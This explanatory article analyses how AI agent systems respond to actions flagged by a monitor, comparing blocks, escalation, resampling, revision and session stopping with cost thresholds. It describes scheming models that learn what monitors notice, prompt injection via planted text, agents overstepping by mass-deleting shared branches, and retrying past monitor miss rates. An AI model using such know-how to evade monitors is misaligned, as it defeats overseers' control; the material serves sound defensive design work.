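# Graded and all-or-nothing responses to a suspicious action by an AI system

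## What happens after a monitor flags an action

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send network requests, and then reads the results. Some of these actions can cause irreversible damage, so developers often place a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor is a model or program that examines each proposed action before it runs. When it flags an action, the surrounding system has to respond, and the possible responses vary widely in their downsides.

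An all-or-nothing response either leaves the action unchanged or discards it entirely. A graded response changes the action or the agent's influence by degrees, or keeps part of the work. The choice between them comes from research on getting useful work out of models that might be scheming, meaning that they pursue a hidden goal and behave well whenever they expect to be caught. The same choice now arises in ordinary coding tools, mostly for more mundane reasons.

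### From proposal to execution

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work on a code base. Local branches are stored on the user's machine, and remote branches are on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete every match. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

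In auto mode, software checks replace most of the user's approvals. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the project folder, which version control can reverse. A mass deletion on a server qualifies for neither exemption, so it goes to the monitor, a second language model. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary, because a persuasive rationalisation could change its decision. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action. If it decides to block, it reasons at length and decides again.

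Many monitors produce a number instead of a bare yes or no. The suspicion score is the number a monitor gives an action, ideally the probability that it is harmful, and the threshold is the score at which the system changes from one response to another. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, get such a number out of a language model by asking whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "true" at the point where it must answer. (Whether actions scored at 0.3 turn out harmful three times in ten, which is what calibration means, is another matter.)

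If the action runs, its result enters the agent's context, and the agent builds on it when proposing its next action. If the action does not run, the agent receives whatever the system returns instead, such as a bare refusal or an explanation.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, an environment with limits on files and network access. A reviewing model checks only the agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

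### The responses

Suppose the branch deletion scores above the threshold. The system could do any of the following.

- A block discards the action. The delete command does not run, and every branch stays, including the ones that really were rubbish.
- Stopping the session ends the agent's work altogether. The branches survive, and whatever else the user wanted done that afternoon stays undone.
- Escalation passes the decision to a human. The user sees the command and approves or rejects it.
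- Fallback passes the task to a less capable or more trusted model. That model starts from the same request and makes its own attempt, perhaps a clumsier one.
- Revision changes the flagged action so that the harmful part goes and the useful part stays. The command shrinks to local branches whose contents already exist elsewhere.
- Resampling discards the flagged action and draws another from the same model. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the second draw may be a harmless listing of branches, or the same deletion again.
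- Soft weighting lets two models share influence over the action, in proportions that depend on the suspicion score. At a low score the agent's preferences nearly settle the next command, and at a high score the trusted model's do.

Blocks, stopped sessions and full fallbacks are all-or-nothing responses, while revision and soft weighting are graded. Resampling discards the flagged action entirely, but it is still graded because the agent stays in charge of the task. Escalation is harder to classify because the agent loses the decision completely, but the human may then choose any of the other responses.

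### Three meanings of "graded"

People use "graded" for three mechanisms, and an argument for one need not carry over to the others.

Revision makes the flagged action milder. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) introduces a checker that suggests safer replacements for agents' commands. For example, it proposes replacing "chmod 777", which lets every account on a machine alter a file, with "chmod 755", which lets only the owner alter it but still lets the agent do most of what it was trying to do.

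A system can also choose among several responses by score or risk level. AgentTrust does this too. It gives each action a risk level from none to critical and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review (escalation to a human or to a second policy). Allow and warn both let the command run, while block and review hold it back. The four verdicts therefore lead to only two outcomes at the moment of execution, and none of them makes a command less destructive. The choice can also depend on more than risk. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes automatic approval for low-risk actions, and for high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

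Sharing influence between models is different again, and the cleanest formula for it comes from work on prediction, where nobody is acting at all. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, combine a trained model with a fallback:

P(y) = w · P_model(y) + (1 − w) · P_fallback(y)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It never increases as an input gets farther from the training data, and it approaches zero in the limit. For an agent, the suspicion score would replace this distance. Suppose the agent gives the mass deletion a probability of 80%, a trusted model gives it 5%, and the suspicion score has lowered w to 0.3. The mixture then deletes the branches with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%. The resulting command still deletes either all the branches or none of them, so soft weighting changes the probability of the damage but not its size.

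Ziomek and colleagues also separate the question of when to stop trusting the model from the question of what to use instead, which a single score tends to blur. Their distance measure addresses only the first question, and so does a suspicion score. A score of 0.9 on the deletion is a reason to distrust the command, but it doesn't show which branches the user wanted to delete.

### How real systems combine them

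Few current products fit one label. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. This response both stops the command and asks the agent to come up with its own revision. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) keeps those limits and adds hard denials for actions the monitor should never approve, such as sending code or secrets outside. Codex aborts the current turn after three consecutive denials, or ten among the last fifty reviews.

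Research prototypes work in much the same way. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a blocked agent gets feedback and tries again from the same state. If it runs out of attempts, the task counts as a failure. As a last step, the guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) impose a permanent block and alert a human, who receives the whole history.

Chat products choose a response based on the subject of the flagged text. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged biology request to Opus 5.5 goes to the less capable Opus 5, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead of switching models. These are the same responses used for an agent's actions, but the trigger here is a request or text the model has read.

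*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

### Safety and usefulness

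Every response to a flagged action trades safety against usefulness. Safety is how little harm gets through, and usefulness is how much legitimate work gets done, after subtracting the delays and interruptions. For agents under attack, *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures safety by the share of planted malicious tasks that the agent completes and usefulness by the share of the user's own tasks that it completes.

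Evaluating a monitor requires both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of users' tasks that the agent completes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, planted malicious instructions in the tool outputs that an agent read, and ran the same agent with two monitors in the same framework. With one monitor, about 4% of attacks succeeded, but the agent refused nearly everything and completed only 0.6% of the users' tasks. With the other, which the researchers had trained to ask for revisions, about 6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62% of the tasks.

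With no monitor, attacks succeeded 99% of the time and the agent completed under 2% of users' tasks, because it was carrying out the attacker's tasks instead. A response to a flagged action can therefore both reduce harm and increase the number of tasks completed when the harm was displacing users' work. More often, reducing harm makes the system less useful to some legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

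### Three sources of harmful actions

The best response also depends on why the agent proposed the action.

Most of the documented cases are honest mistakes. The agent is trying to help but misjudges what a command will affect or takes more initiative than the user would approve, as with the branches. An explanation is often enough to correct it. If the agent is told that nobody authorised changes on the server, it can restrict itself to local branches or ask for permission. Blocking the action without giving a reason makes this kind of correction much less likely, and stopping the session prevents it.

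An agent can also be misled by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them instead of the user's task. The user's task is still legitimate, which is a reason to save it. But the planted text stays in the agent's context, so a new sample from the same model is exposed to it again, and a fallback model that reads the same file may also follow it. In their training data, Sun and colleagues labelled hijacked tasks for revision and reserved refusal for harmful requests from the user, which contain no legitimate task to save.

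A scheming model undermines responses that rely on its cooperation. It can learn from feedback what the monitor notices. A revision it writes still serves its hidden goal, and a second sample from the model may too. Taking the work away from the model looks much better when the model is scheming than when it has made an honest mistake. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, since a model that hides its intent may make requests that look benign.

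It is hard to say how often this happens. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. OpenAI ran a separate monitor over tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that this produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and that no real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. This is somewhat reassuring, but scheming that the monitor failed to detect would not appear in these counts.

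A flag does not identify the source of the action. The same delete command could come from any of the three sources, and the system has to respond before anyone knows which.

### Why most flags are wrong

Most flagged actions are harmless. For example, an agent might propose 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The monitor's miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, is 10%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions it flags, is 1%.

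| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | about 118 | about 9,882 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 118 flags are right, or about 15%. The monitor has done a lot, since an action picked at random is harmful one time in 500 and a flagged one about one time in seven. It is just that 1% of a very large number beats 90% of a very small one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, applies the standard name for overlooking this, the base-rate fallacy. In general, where π is the share of actions that are harmful:

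share of flags that are right = π × (1 − miss rate) / [π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other. Auto mode's quick filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones, while the full two-stage check flags 0.4% and misses 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. At these rates, the quick filter in the running example would flag nearly 870 actions, about 2% of them harmful. The full check would flag fewer than 60, nearly 30% of them harmful, but would miss about two more harmful actions than the quick filter.

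Abbasi and colleagues found the same thing with whole sessions. One of their detectors scores an attacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. It also flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the mix of work, and is likely to be higher for an agent that mostly handles deletions and deployments than for one that fixes typos.

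The two missed actions in the table run no matter how the system responds to flags. Only a response that also acts below the threshold, as soft weighting can, affects them. About 100 of the 118 responses are to harmless work. If each flag stops a session, these false alarms could ruin about 100 sessions. The system could instead send the agent back to try again after each flag. According to Anthropic's account of its own agent, a false alarm then leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way.

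## When a cut-off is the best rule and when a graded response is

A flag that is wrong 85% of the time can still justify a block, because the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose the agent wants to delete one branch on the shared server. If the branch holds a colleague's unfinished work, rebuilding it takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. If the branch is rubbish and the system blocks the deletion anyway, the user loses 10 minutes finding out why and doing the job by hand. Call the first cost H, for harm, and the second B, for a wrong block, and let p be the probability that the action is harmful. (The arithmetic below takes p as correct, which real suspicion scores often aren't.)

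### The two-way threshold

Letting the action run costs pH on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p)B, since a block only wastes anything if the action was harmless. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

block when p > B / (B + H)

With H = 1000 and B = 10, the threshold is 10/1010, or just under 1%.

In the running example of 10,000 actions, the flagged ones are far above this threshold, and the unflagged ones, of which about 0.02% are harmful, are far below it, so blocking every flagged action is the right rule with these numbers. Without a monitor, we would lose 20,000 minutes to the 20 harmful actions. Blocking reduces the loss to about 3,000 minutes, with 2,000 from the two missed actions and 1,000 from the 100 or so wrong blocks. Even the quick filter in Claude Code's auto mode, whose flags would be right only about 2% of the time here, is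 above the threshold.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold and makes the same point about banks, which can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so a team that can't put a dollar value on a lost branch can still set it by deciding how many wrong blocks it would accept to prevent one loss. If the answer is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A classifier that picks the more likely label uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

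The ratio also changes from one action to the next. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. An agent's actions vary at least as much. If version control can undo a bad edit in 20 minutes, H is 20 and the threshold is 33%. A score of 5% should stop the deletion on the server but let the edit through, so a system that uses one threshold for everything will get one of them wrong.

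### Actions that cannot be half done

Now let the response vary in strength, from x = 0, which leaves the action alone, to x = 1, which takes it away entirely. The simplest assumption is that each extra bit of strength removes the same amount of harm and the same amount of usefulness:

expected loss = pH(1 − x) + (1 − p)Bx = pH + x[(1 − p)B − pH]

This is a straight line in x, so the best x is 1 if the bracket is negative and 0 if it is positive. At the threshold, the bracket is zero and every x does equally well. At p = 5%, allowing the action loses 50 minutes on average and blocking it loses 9.5. A half-strength response (x = 0.5) loses the average of the two, almost 30 minutes.

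For a single deletion, half strength can only mean a coin toss: the command runs half the time. Soft weighting has the same problem. Its expected loss on one irreversible command is a weighted average of what each model would lose alone, so it never beats giving the whole decision to whichever model has the lower expected loss. (A model that adapts to the rule breaks this argument, because p then depends on the response.)

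Some actions do more harm when half done than when finished or never started. For example, if an agent stops halfway through moving a database to a new format, neither the old software nor the new can read it. The best response to such actions is again all or nothing.

Even when an action can be split, a partial response may not be the best one. Suppose one command deletes 40 branches, with the same totals of H = 1000 and B = 10 spread evenly over them. If every branch is equally likely to matter, deleting 20 of them halves both the expected harm and the benefit, so the expected loss still follows a straight line and no partial deletion beats both extremes. But suppose the main code base already contains the contents of 30 branches, which gives each a 0.1% chance of mattering, while the other 10 have a 5% chance each. Deleting all 40 then loses about 13 minutes on average, deleting none loses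 about 10, and deleting only the 30 loses about 3. This looks like a graded response to the user, but the system has only applied the 1% threshold to each branch separately.

### When the first cuts do most of the good

A report with one sensitive paragraph behaves differently from a single branch. Say the agent is about to email such a report to a client. Taking out a few names removes much of the danger and hardly any of the value. Taking out the whole paragraph removes nearly all the danger. Every cut after that mostly destroys useful text. A simple formula with this general shape squares each loss in its own variable:

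expected loss = pH(1 − x)² + (1 − p)Bx²

At half strength, only a quarter of the harm remains and only a quarter of the usefulness is gone. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best strength:

x* = pH / (pH + (1 − p)B)

At p = 1% this is 10/19.9, or about 0.5, so the best response is about half strength. For a deletion, the same probability made running and blocking almost equally good choices.

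| Probability of harm | Loss from allowing | Loss from blocking | Best x, linear losses | Best x, squared losses | Loss at that x, squared losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 200.0 | 8.0 | 1 | 0.96 | 7.7 |

The graded response helps most near the two-way threshold, where it halves the loss from the better all-or-nothing response, the largest reduction possible under this formula. It helps much less at 0.1%, where allowing the action was already close to right, or at 20%, where blocking it was.

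Squaring has a concrete meaning. We can divide a report into many small passages and give each a number t, with the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A passage's share of the usefulness is proportional to 2t and its share of the harm to 2(1 − t), so passages with t near 0 are mostly dangerous and those with t near 1 are mostly useful. A response of strength x removes every passage with t below x. If the report was harmless, the lost usefulness is the integral of 2t from 0 to x, which is x². If it was harmful, the remaining harm is the integral of 2(1 − t) from x to 1, which is (1 − x)².

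*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) does this calculation for weather-style forecasts and gets the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves the equivalent statement that the Brier score averages the regret from yes-or-no decisions over every possible cost ratio. The squared case therefore combines many all-or-nothing decisions, one per passage, each with its own threshold. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) covers the opposite extreme, where all the weight is on a single cost ratio and only one yes-or-no decision remains, which is the case of the single branch.

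Real documents may not be spread evenly between those extremes. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares the Brier score, which weights all ratios equally, with the logarithmic score, which puts far more weight on ratios near 0 and 1. A report with one bad paragraph seems closer to the logarithmic pattern, since most of its text is clearly fine and a small part is clearly bad.

Suppose the paragraph carries 99% of the possible harm and 5% of the usefulness. Then the paragraph has H = 990 and B = 0.5, which gives a threshold of about 0.05%, and the rest of the report has H = 10 and B = 9.5, which gives a threshold of about 49%. When the probability is between those thresholds, the best response is to cut the paragraph and send the rest. At p = 5%, the expected loss from doing this is about 1 minute, compared with 9.5 for blocking the report and 50 for sending everything. This reduction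 is far larger than the squared formula allows because the dangerous text is cleanly separated from the useful text, but it depends on the system finding the right paragraph.

### How many levels are enough

Cutting one paragraph is a single discrete option, yet in that example it does everything a continuous dial could do. With squared losses a dial is strictly better, but not by much once there is something between allowing and blocking. Using strength x where x* would be best adds this to the expected loss:

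(pH + (1 − p)B) × (x − x*)²

If the system can only allow or block an action, its response can be as far as 0.5 from the best strength. Adding one revision of half strength reduces the largest possible gap to 0.25, which cuts the worst case, relative to the bracket in front, to a quarter. With H = 1000 and B = 10, the system would allow actions below a probability of about 0.3%, revise those up to about 2.9% and block the rest. If the best strengths are spread evenly and the bracket is the same for all actions, this one middle option captures 75% of what a continuous response saves over an all-or-nothing one. Five evenly spaced levels, including allow and block, capture about 94%.

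The economics of electricity rationing has a similar result. McAfee's *Coarse Matching* starts from California's rolling blackouts, which cut off nearly everyone in turn regardless of how badly they needed power. Ideally, a long priority queue would give the most reliable supply to the customers who value power most. McAfee proves that two classes, high and low priority, capture at least half of the gain from an infinitely fine queue if the distributions of customers' values and of supply meet certain regularity conditions. The share is 75% if both distributions are uniform and about 63% if both are normal. McAfee also cites the economist Robert Wilson's result that, with n classes, the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Finer gradation has quickly diminishing returns both here and in matching responses to suspicion scores, though the two problems aren't the same.

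This result depends on the regularity conditions, though. McAfee constructs a distribution with extreme values at both ends for which the share captured by two classes falls towards zero, because the value lies in separating the very top from everyone else, and a single dividing line that does this lumps the middle with the bottom. The parallel for agents would be a few actions that are vastly more harmful than the rest. Those deserve their own level, and Claude Code's hard denials for sending secrets outside seem to be one such level.

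Intermediate responses are an old idea in software assistants. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read a user's email and tried to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut filled in an appointment when it could work out the day and time. Otherwise, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz argues that an assistant should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. Opening the calendar at the right week is a worthwhile intermediate response because it keeps much of the value of a full appointment and avoids most of the harm of a wrong one.

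### A third option at a fixed price

The system can also pay for better information. Suppose a human can look at the proposed deletion and decide correctly every time, at a cost of c = 2 minutes. There are now three expected losses to compare: pH for allowing, (1 − p)B for blocking and c for escalating. Escalation is the cheapest when

c/H < p < 1 − c/B

With H = 1000, B = 10 and c = 2, the system should escalate between 0.2% and 80%.

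The rule no longer uses the old threshold of 1%, which now lies well inside the band where a human decides. The human helps most at that point, because escalation takes 2 minutes while the best automatic response loses 9.9 on average. Blocking makes sense only above 80%, where the human would approve so rarely that asking wastes time. In the running example, sending all 118 flags to the reviewer takes 236 minutes, compared with the 1,000 lost to wrong blocks. Another 2,000 minutes are still lost to the two missed actions. If a review takes longer than BH/(B + H), or about 9.9 minutes, escalation isn't worthwhile at any probability.

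*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces this idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on what became known as the reject option. A classifier may decline to answer at a fixed loss, c, and should do so whenever its expected loss from answering would exceed c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the case of two labels and a loss of 1 for either mistake, where the classifier declines whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, that band runs from 20% to 80%. The agent's band extends much lower, to 0.2%, because a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a wrong block.

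Doctors reason the same way about tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without a test if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and order the test if it is in between. LookOut could similarly do nothing, go ahead or ask the user.

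The same calculation still appears in current work on language models, sometimes with only one threshold. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) sets a penalty of 0 for sending a support ticket to the right team, 1 for leaving it to human triage and 5 for sending it to the wrong team. The model should then route a ticket only if it is at least 80% likely to be right, because a 20% chance of a penalty of 5 gives an expected penalty of 1, the same as for human triage. An agent can also face the choice repeatedly as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a cheap model that can call in a stronger one at any point while writing an answer, and shows that the optimal policy still has a threshold.

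It is optimistic to assume that the reviewer never errs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a system should generally defer to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking, and that these cases aren't necessarily the ones where the system is most uncertain. A reviewer's errors raise the expected loss from deferring, so the band of cases in which the system should defer narrows at both ends.

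Bands have a practical advantage over a dial because they need less precise probabilities. *Classification with Rejection* points out that once a probability is clearly past a threshold, its exact value doesn't matter. Here, an action at 5% and an action at 50% both go to the human, so confusing the two does no damage. With squared losses and no reviewer, mistaking 5% for 50% would raise the chosen strength from 0.84 to 0.99.

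### Budgets and coin tosses

So far the system could request as many reviews as it liked, at 2 minutes each, but many teams have a fixed number. *ReDAct* (2026), for example, has a small model act in text-based environments and hand the steps it is uncertain about to a larger, more expensive model. The researchers used 100 calibration episodes to find the uncertainty threshold that would fit a budget of five calls to the large model per episode on average.

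A budget can also be a limit on risk. A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides by itself, and its selective risk is the average loss on those cases. *GLiDE* (2026) uses both to describe a rule that automates only sufficiently confident answers, and notes that requiring more confidence usually lowers coverage, with the aim of lowering risk. Franc and colleagues compare three goals: minimising total loss when each rejection carries a penalty, maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk, and minimising selective risk at a required coverage. All three lead to the same kind of rule. The system accepts cases with an expected loss below some threshold, rejects those above it, and chooses at random, with weighted odds, for cases exactly on it.

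Suppose a team can review 50 actions a day, and its monitor uses only a few distinct scores. Today 40 actions score 1%, 30 score 5% and 10 score 50%. Without a review, the system would allow or block each action, whichever has the lower expected loss. That loss is 9.9 minutes per action at 1%, 9.5 at 5% and 5 at 50%, and a review prevents it. The reviewers should therefore see all 40 actions at 1% and 10 of the 30 at 5%, while the system blocks the 10 at 50% without a review. With these losses, reviewing the highest scores first would save less time.

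A plain threshold can't produce this result, since it would send either 40 or 70 actions for review. Sending each of the 30 actions at 5% with probability one third fills the quota on average, and drawing exactly ten of them at random fills it exactly. Choosing at random does no harm because there is no reason to prefer one of the 30 over another. In effect, the shortage makes a review count as 9.5 minutes instead of 2, the point at which reviewing and blocking those actions are equally good.

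*Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) proves a similar result for a decision-maker who must meet a quota. When scores fall into bins, the best rule randomises in at most one bin. As the bins get finer, the rule approaches a pure threshold with no randomisation.

The classic version of this result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). Applied to monitoring, it gives the rule that catches the most harmful actions while blocking at most a given share of harmless ones. For each observation, the system calculates how many times more likely a harmful action is to produce it than a harmless one. It blocks the action if this ratio is above a cut-off, allows it if the ratio is below, and randomises only when the ratio equals the cut-off.

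Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, has an example that shows how much the coin can matter when scores are coarse. Translated to a monitor with three verdicts, the numbers are:

| Verdict | Share of harmless actions | Share of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 5% | 0.2% |
| High | 15% | 99% |

Suppose the team will accept blocking at most 5% of harmless actions. Blocking every action rated "high" would block 15% of harmless actions, three times the limit. Blocking every action rated "medium" would meet the limit exactly but catch only 0.2% of harmful actions. Blocking a random third of the actions rated "high" would also meet the limit exactly, and would catch 33% of harmful actions.

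Dudley remarks that randomised tests are very rare in practice, since experimenters don't want a result to depend on a random number unrelated to the experiment. A team might feel the same about randomly letting through two thirds of the actions its monitor rates most dangerous. The 5% limit forces it to do this, and that limit may be a poor summary of what the team cares about. If the team can instead assign a loss to each of the two mistakes, Dudley shows that it never needs to randomise. The expected loss is linear in the probability of blocking, so either always blocking or never blocking is at least as good as any mixture of the two. With H = 1000, B = 10 and 20 harmful actions in 10,000, a "high" verdict means a probability of harm of about 1.3%, which is above the threshold, so the team should block every action rated "high".

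## Blocking one action and stopping the whole session

A threshold determines when to block an action, but not how much else to stop. When the branch deletion scores too high, the system can refuse that one command, end the whole session, or halt every job that runs on the same model until someone restarts them. If the flag was wrong, refusing the command wastes a few minutes, ending the session might waste an afternoon, and halting every job can waste days of a company's work.

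### Refusing the action and carrying on

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (24 March 2026) introduced auto mode as a preview for teams. It became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff, and found a false-positive rate of 8.5% for the quick filter and 0.4% for the full check. The full check therefore removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% represents about nine misses among 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.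 Anthropic regards the 17% as a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every command carefully.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action can produce false blocks in many long sessions. If 200 actions reach the monitor in one session and all of them are harmless, the probability that the monitor allows every one is 0.996 to the power of 200, or 45%, so 55% of such sessions contain at least one false block.

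| Harmless actions reviewed | At least one false block, full check (0.4%) | At least one false block, quick filter alone (8.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 50 | 18% | 99% |
| 200 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 98% | over 99.9% |

If every block ended the session, more than half of these 200-action jobs would never finish, even though nothing was wrong with them. With the quick filter alone, half would be stopped by the eighth reviewed action.

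If the agent can continue after a false block, it usually needs only one retry. In 1,000 harmless sessions of 200 actions each, the full check wrongly blocks about 800 actions. If a retry takes a minute and an ended session wastes an hour, continuing wastes about 800 minutes in total, while stopping at the first false block ends about 550 sessions and wastes about 33,000 minutes.

These figures assume that false alarms occur at random. They probably cluster, because a monitor that misjudges a company's own file server will tend to do so every time, and the same number of false alarms then affects fewer sessions. Anthropic reported in August that Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, found a denial in about 10% of its sessions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, random false alarms would produce that share in sessions with only 26 reviewed actions, so a session with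 200 may be longer than is typical for everyday work.

A user who notices a false block can also correct it cheaply. Anthropic's configuration guide lists three remedies. If the agent needs a blocked destination throughout the task, the user adds it to a list of trusted places. If the user never wants to review a certain command again, a rule can allow it. For a one-off, the user simply states the intention and lets the agent try again. The statement has to describe the action itself: "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting the history on the server, but a request to do exactly that does. (Hard denials stay in place whatever the user writes.)

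### The order of responses in Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When the reviewer denies a request, it returns its reason to the agent and instructs it not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent may continue only if it can find a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, the user can then approve one retry of the denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again.

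Without the reviewer, all 720 actions that left the sandbox in OpenAI's snapshot would have interrupted someone. The reviewer denied seven of them, and the agent found a safer route after four of those denials, so only three led to an interruption. This is a 240-fold reduction, close to the roughly 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues give for Codex in general. If every denial had ended the session, seven sessions would have stopped, instead of someone being asked a question three times.

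It is unclear how many of the seven denials were right. Trębacz and colleagues also ran the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, the reviewer's false-positive rate is 0.9%, and 720 harmless requests would produce six or seven denials. Users approve some things they shouldn't, so a few of the seven denials may well have prevented damage. But when nearly every denial could be a false alarm, there is good reason to let the agent carry on afterwards.

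In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the actions that followed planted instructions. It did less well in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With no monitor, the success rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode's perfect result is therefore mostly due to the Claude models themselves, whereas Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these numbers.

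### What ending the session adds

If the system has already blocked an action, ending the session only prevents whatever the agent would have done next. The case for ending a session is therefore much weaker than the case for blocking an action.

Let p be the probability that the agent is after something harmful, and m the probability that it would later get a harmful action past the monitor. H is the cost of the harm, as before, and S is the value of the work that ending the session would destroy. Ending the session is the better choice when pmH is greater than (1 − p)S, or

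end the session when p > S / (S + mH)

In the running example, H is 1,000 minutes and the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Suppose the session holds an hour of unfinished work and a harmful agent would try once more. The threshold for stopping the session is then 60/160, or 37.5%, compared with about 1% for blocking the deletion. Between these thresholds, the best response is to block the action and let the agent continue. A single flag is right about 15% of the time, which is well within that range.

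The result depends on how the agent responds to the refusal. An agent that made an honest mistake will often accept the explanation and stop trying, so m is close to zero and there is rarely a reason to end the session. If an agent instead ignores the refusal and tries ten more times, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 65%. The threshold then falls to about 8%, and the system should end the session at the first flag.

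Independence probably overstates the danger, since a monitor that has recognised one attempt at a deletion is likely to recognise the next. It may understate it for prompt injection, because the planted text can keep steering the agent until a fresh session removes it. (The formula also leaves out deterrence, the possibility that a model behaves differently because it expects to be stopped.)

### How flags add up

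After its first delete command is flagged and denied, the agent proposes a second command that would remove the same branches, and the monitor flags that too. How much more suspicious is this than a single flag?

It is easiest to work with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies them:

new odds = old odds × P(flag if harmful) / P(flag if harmless)

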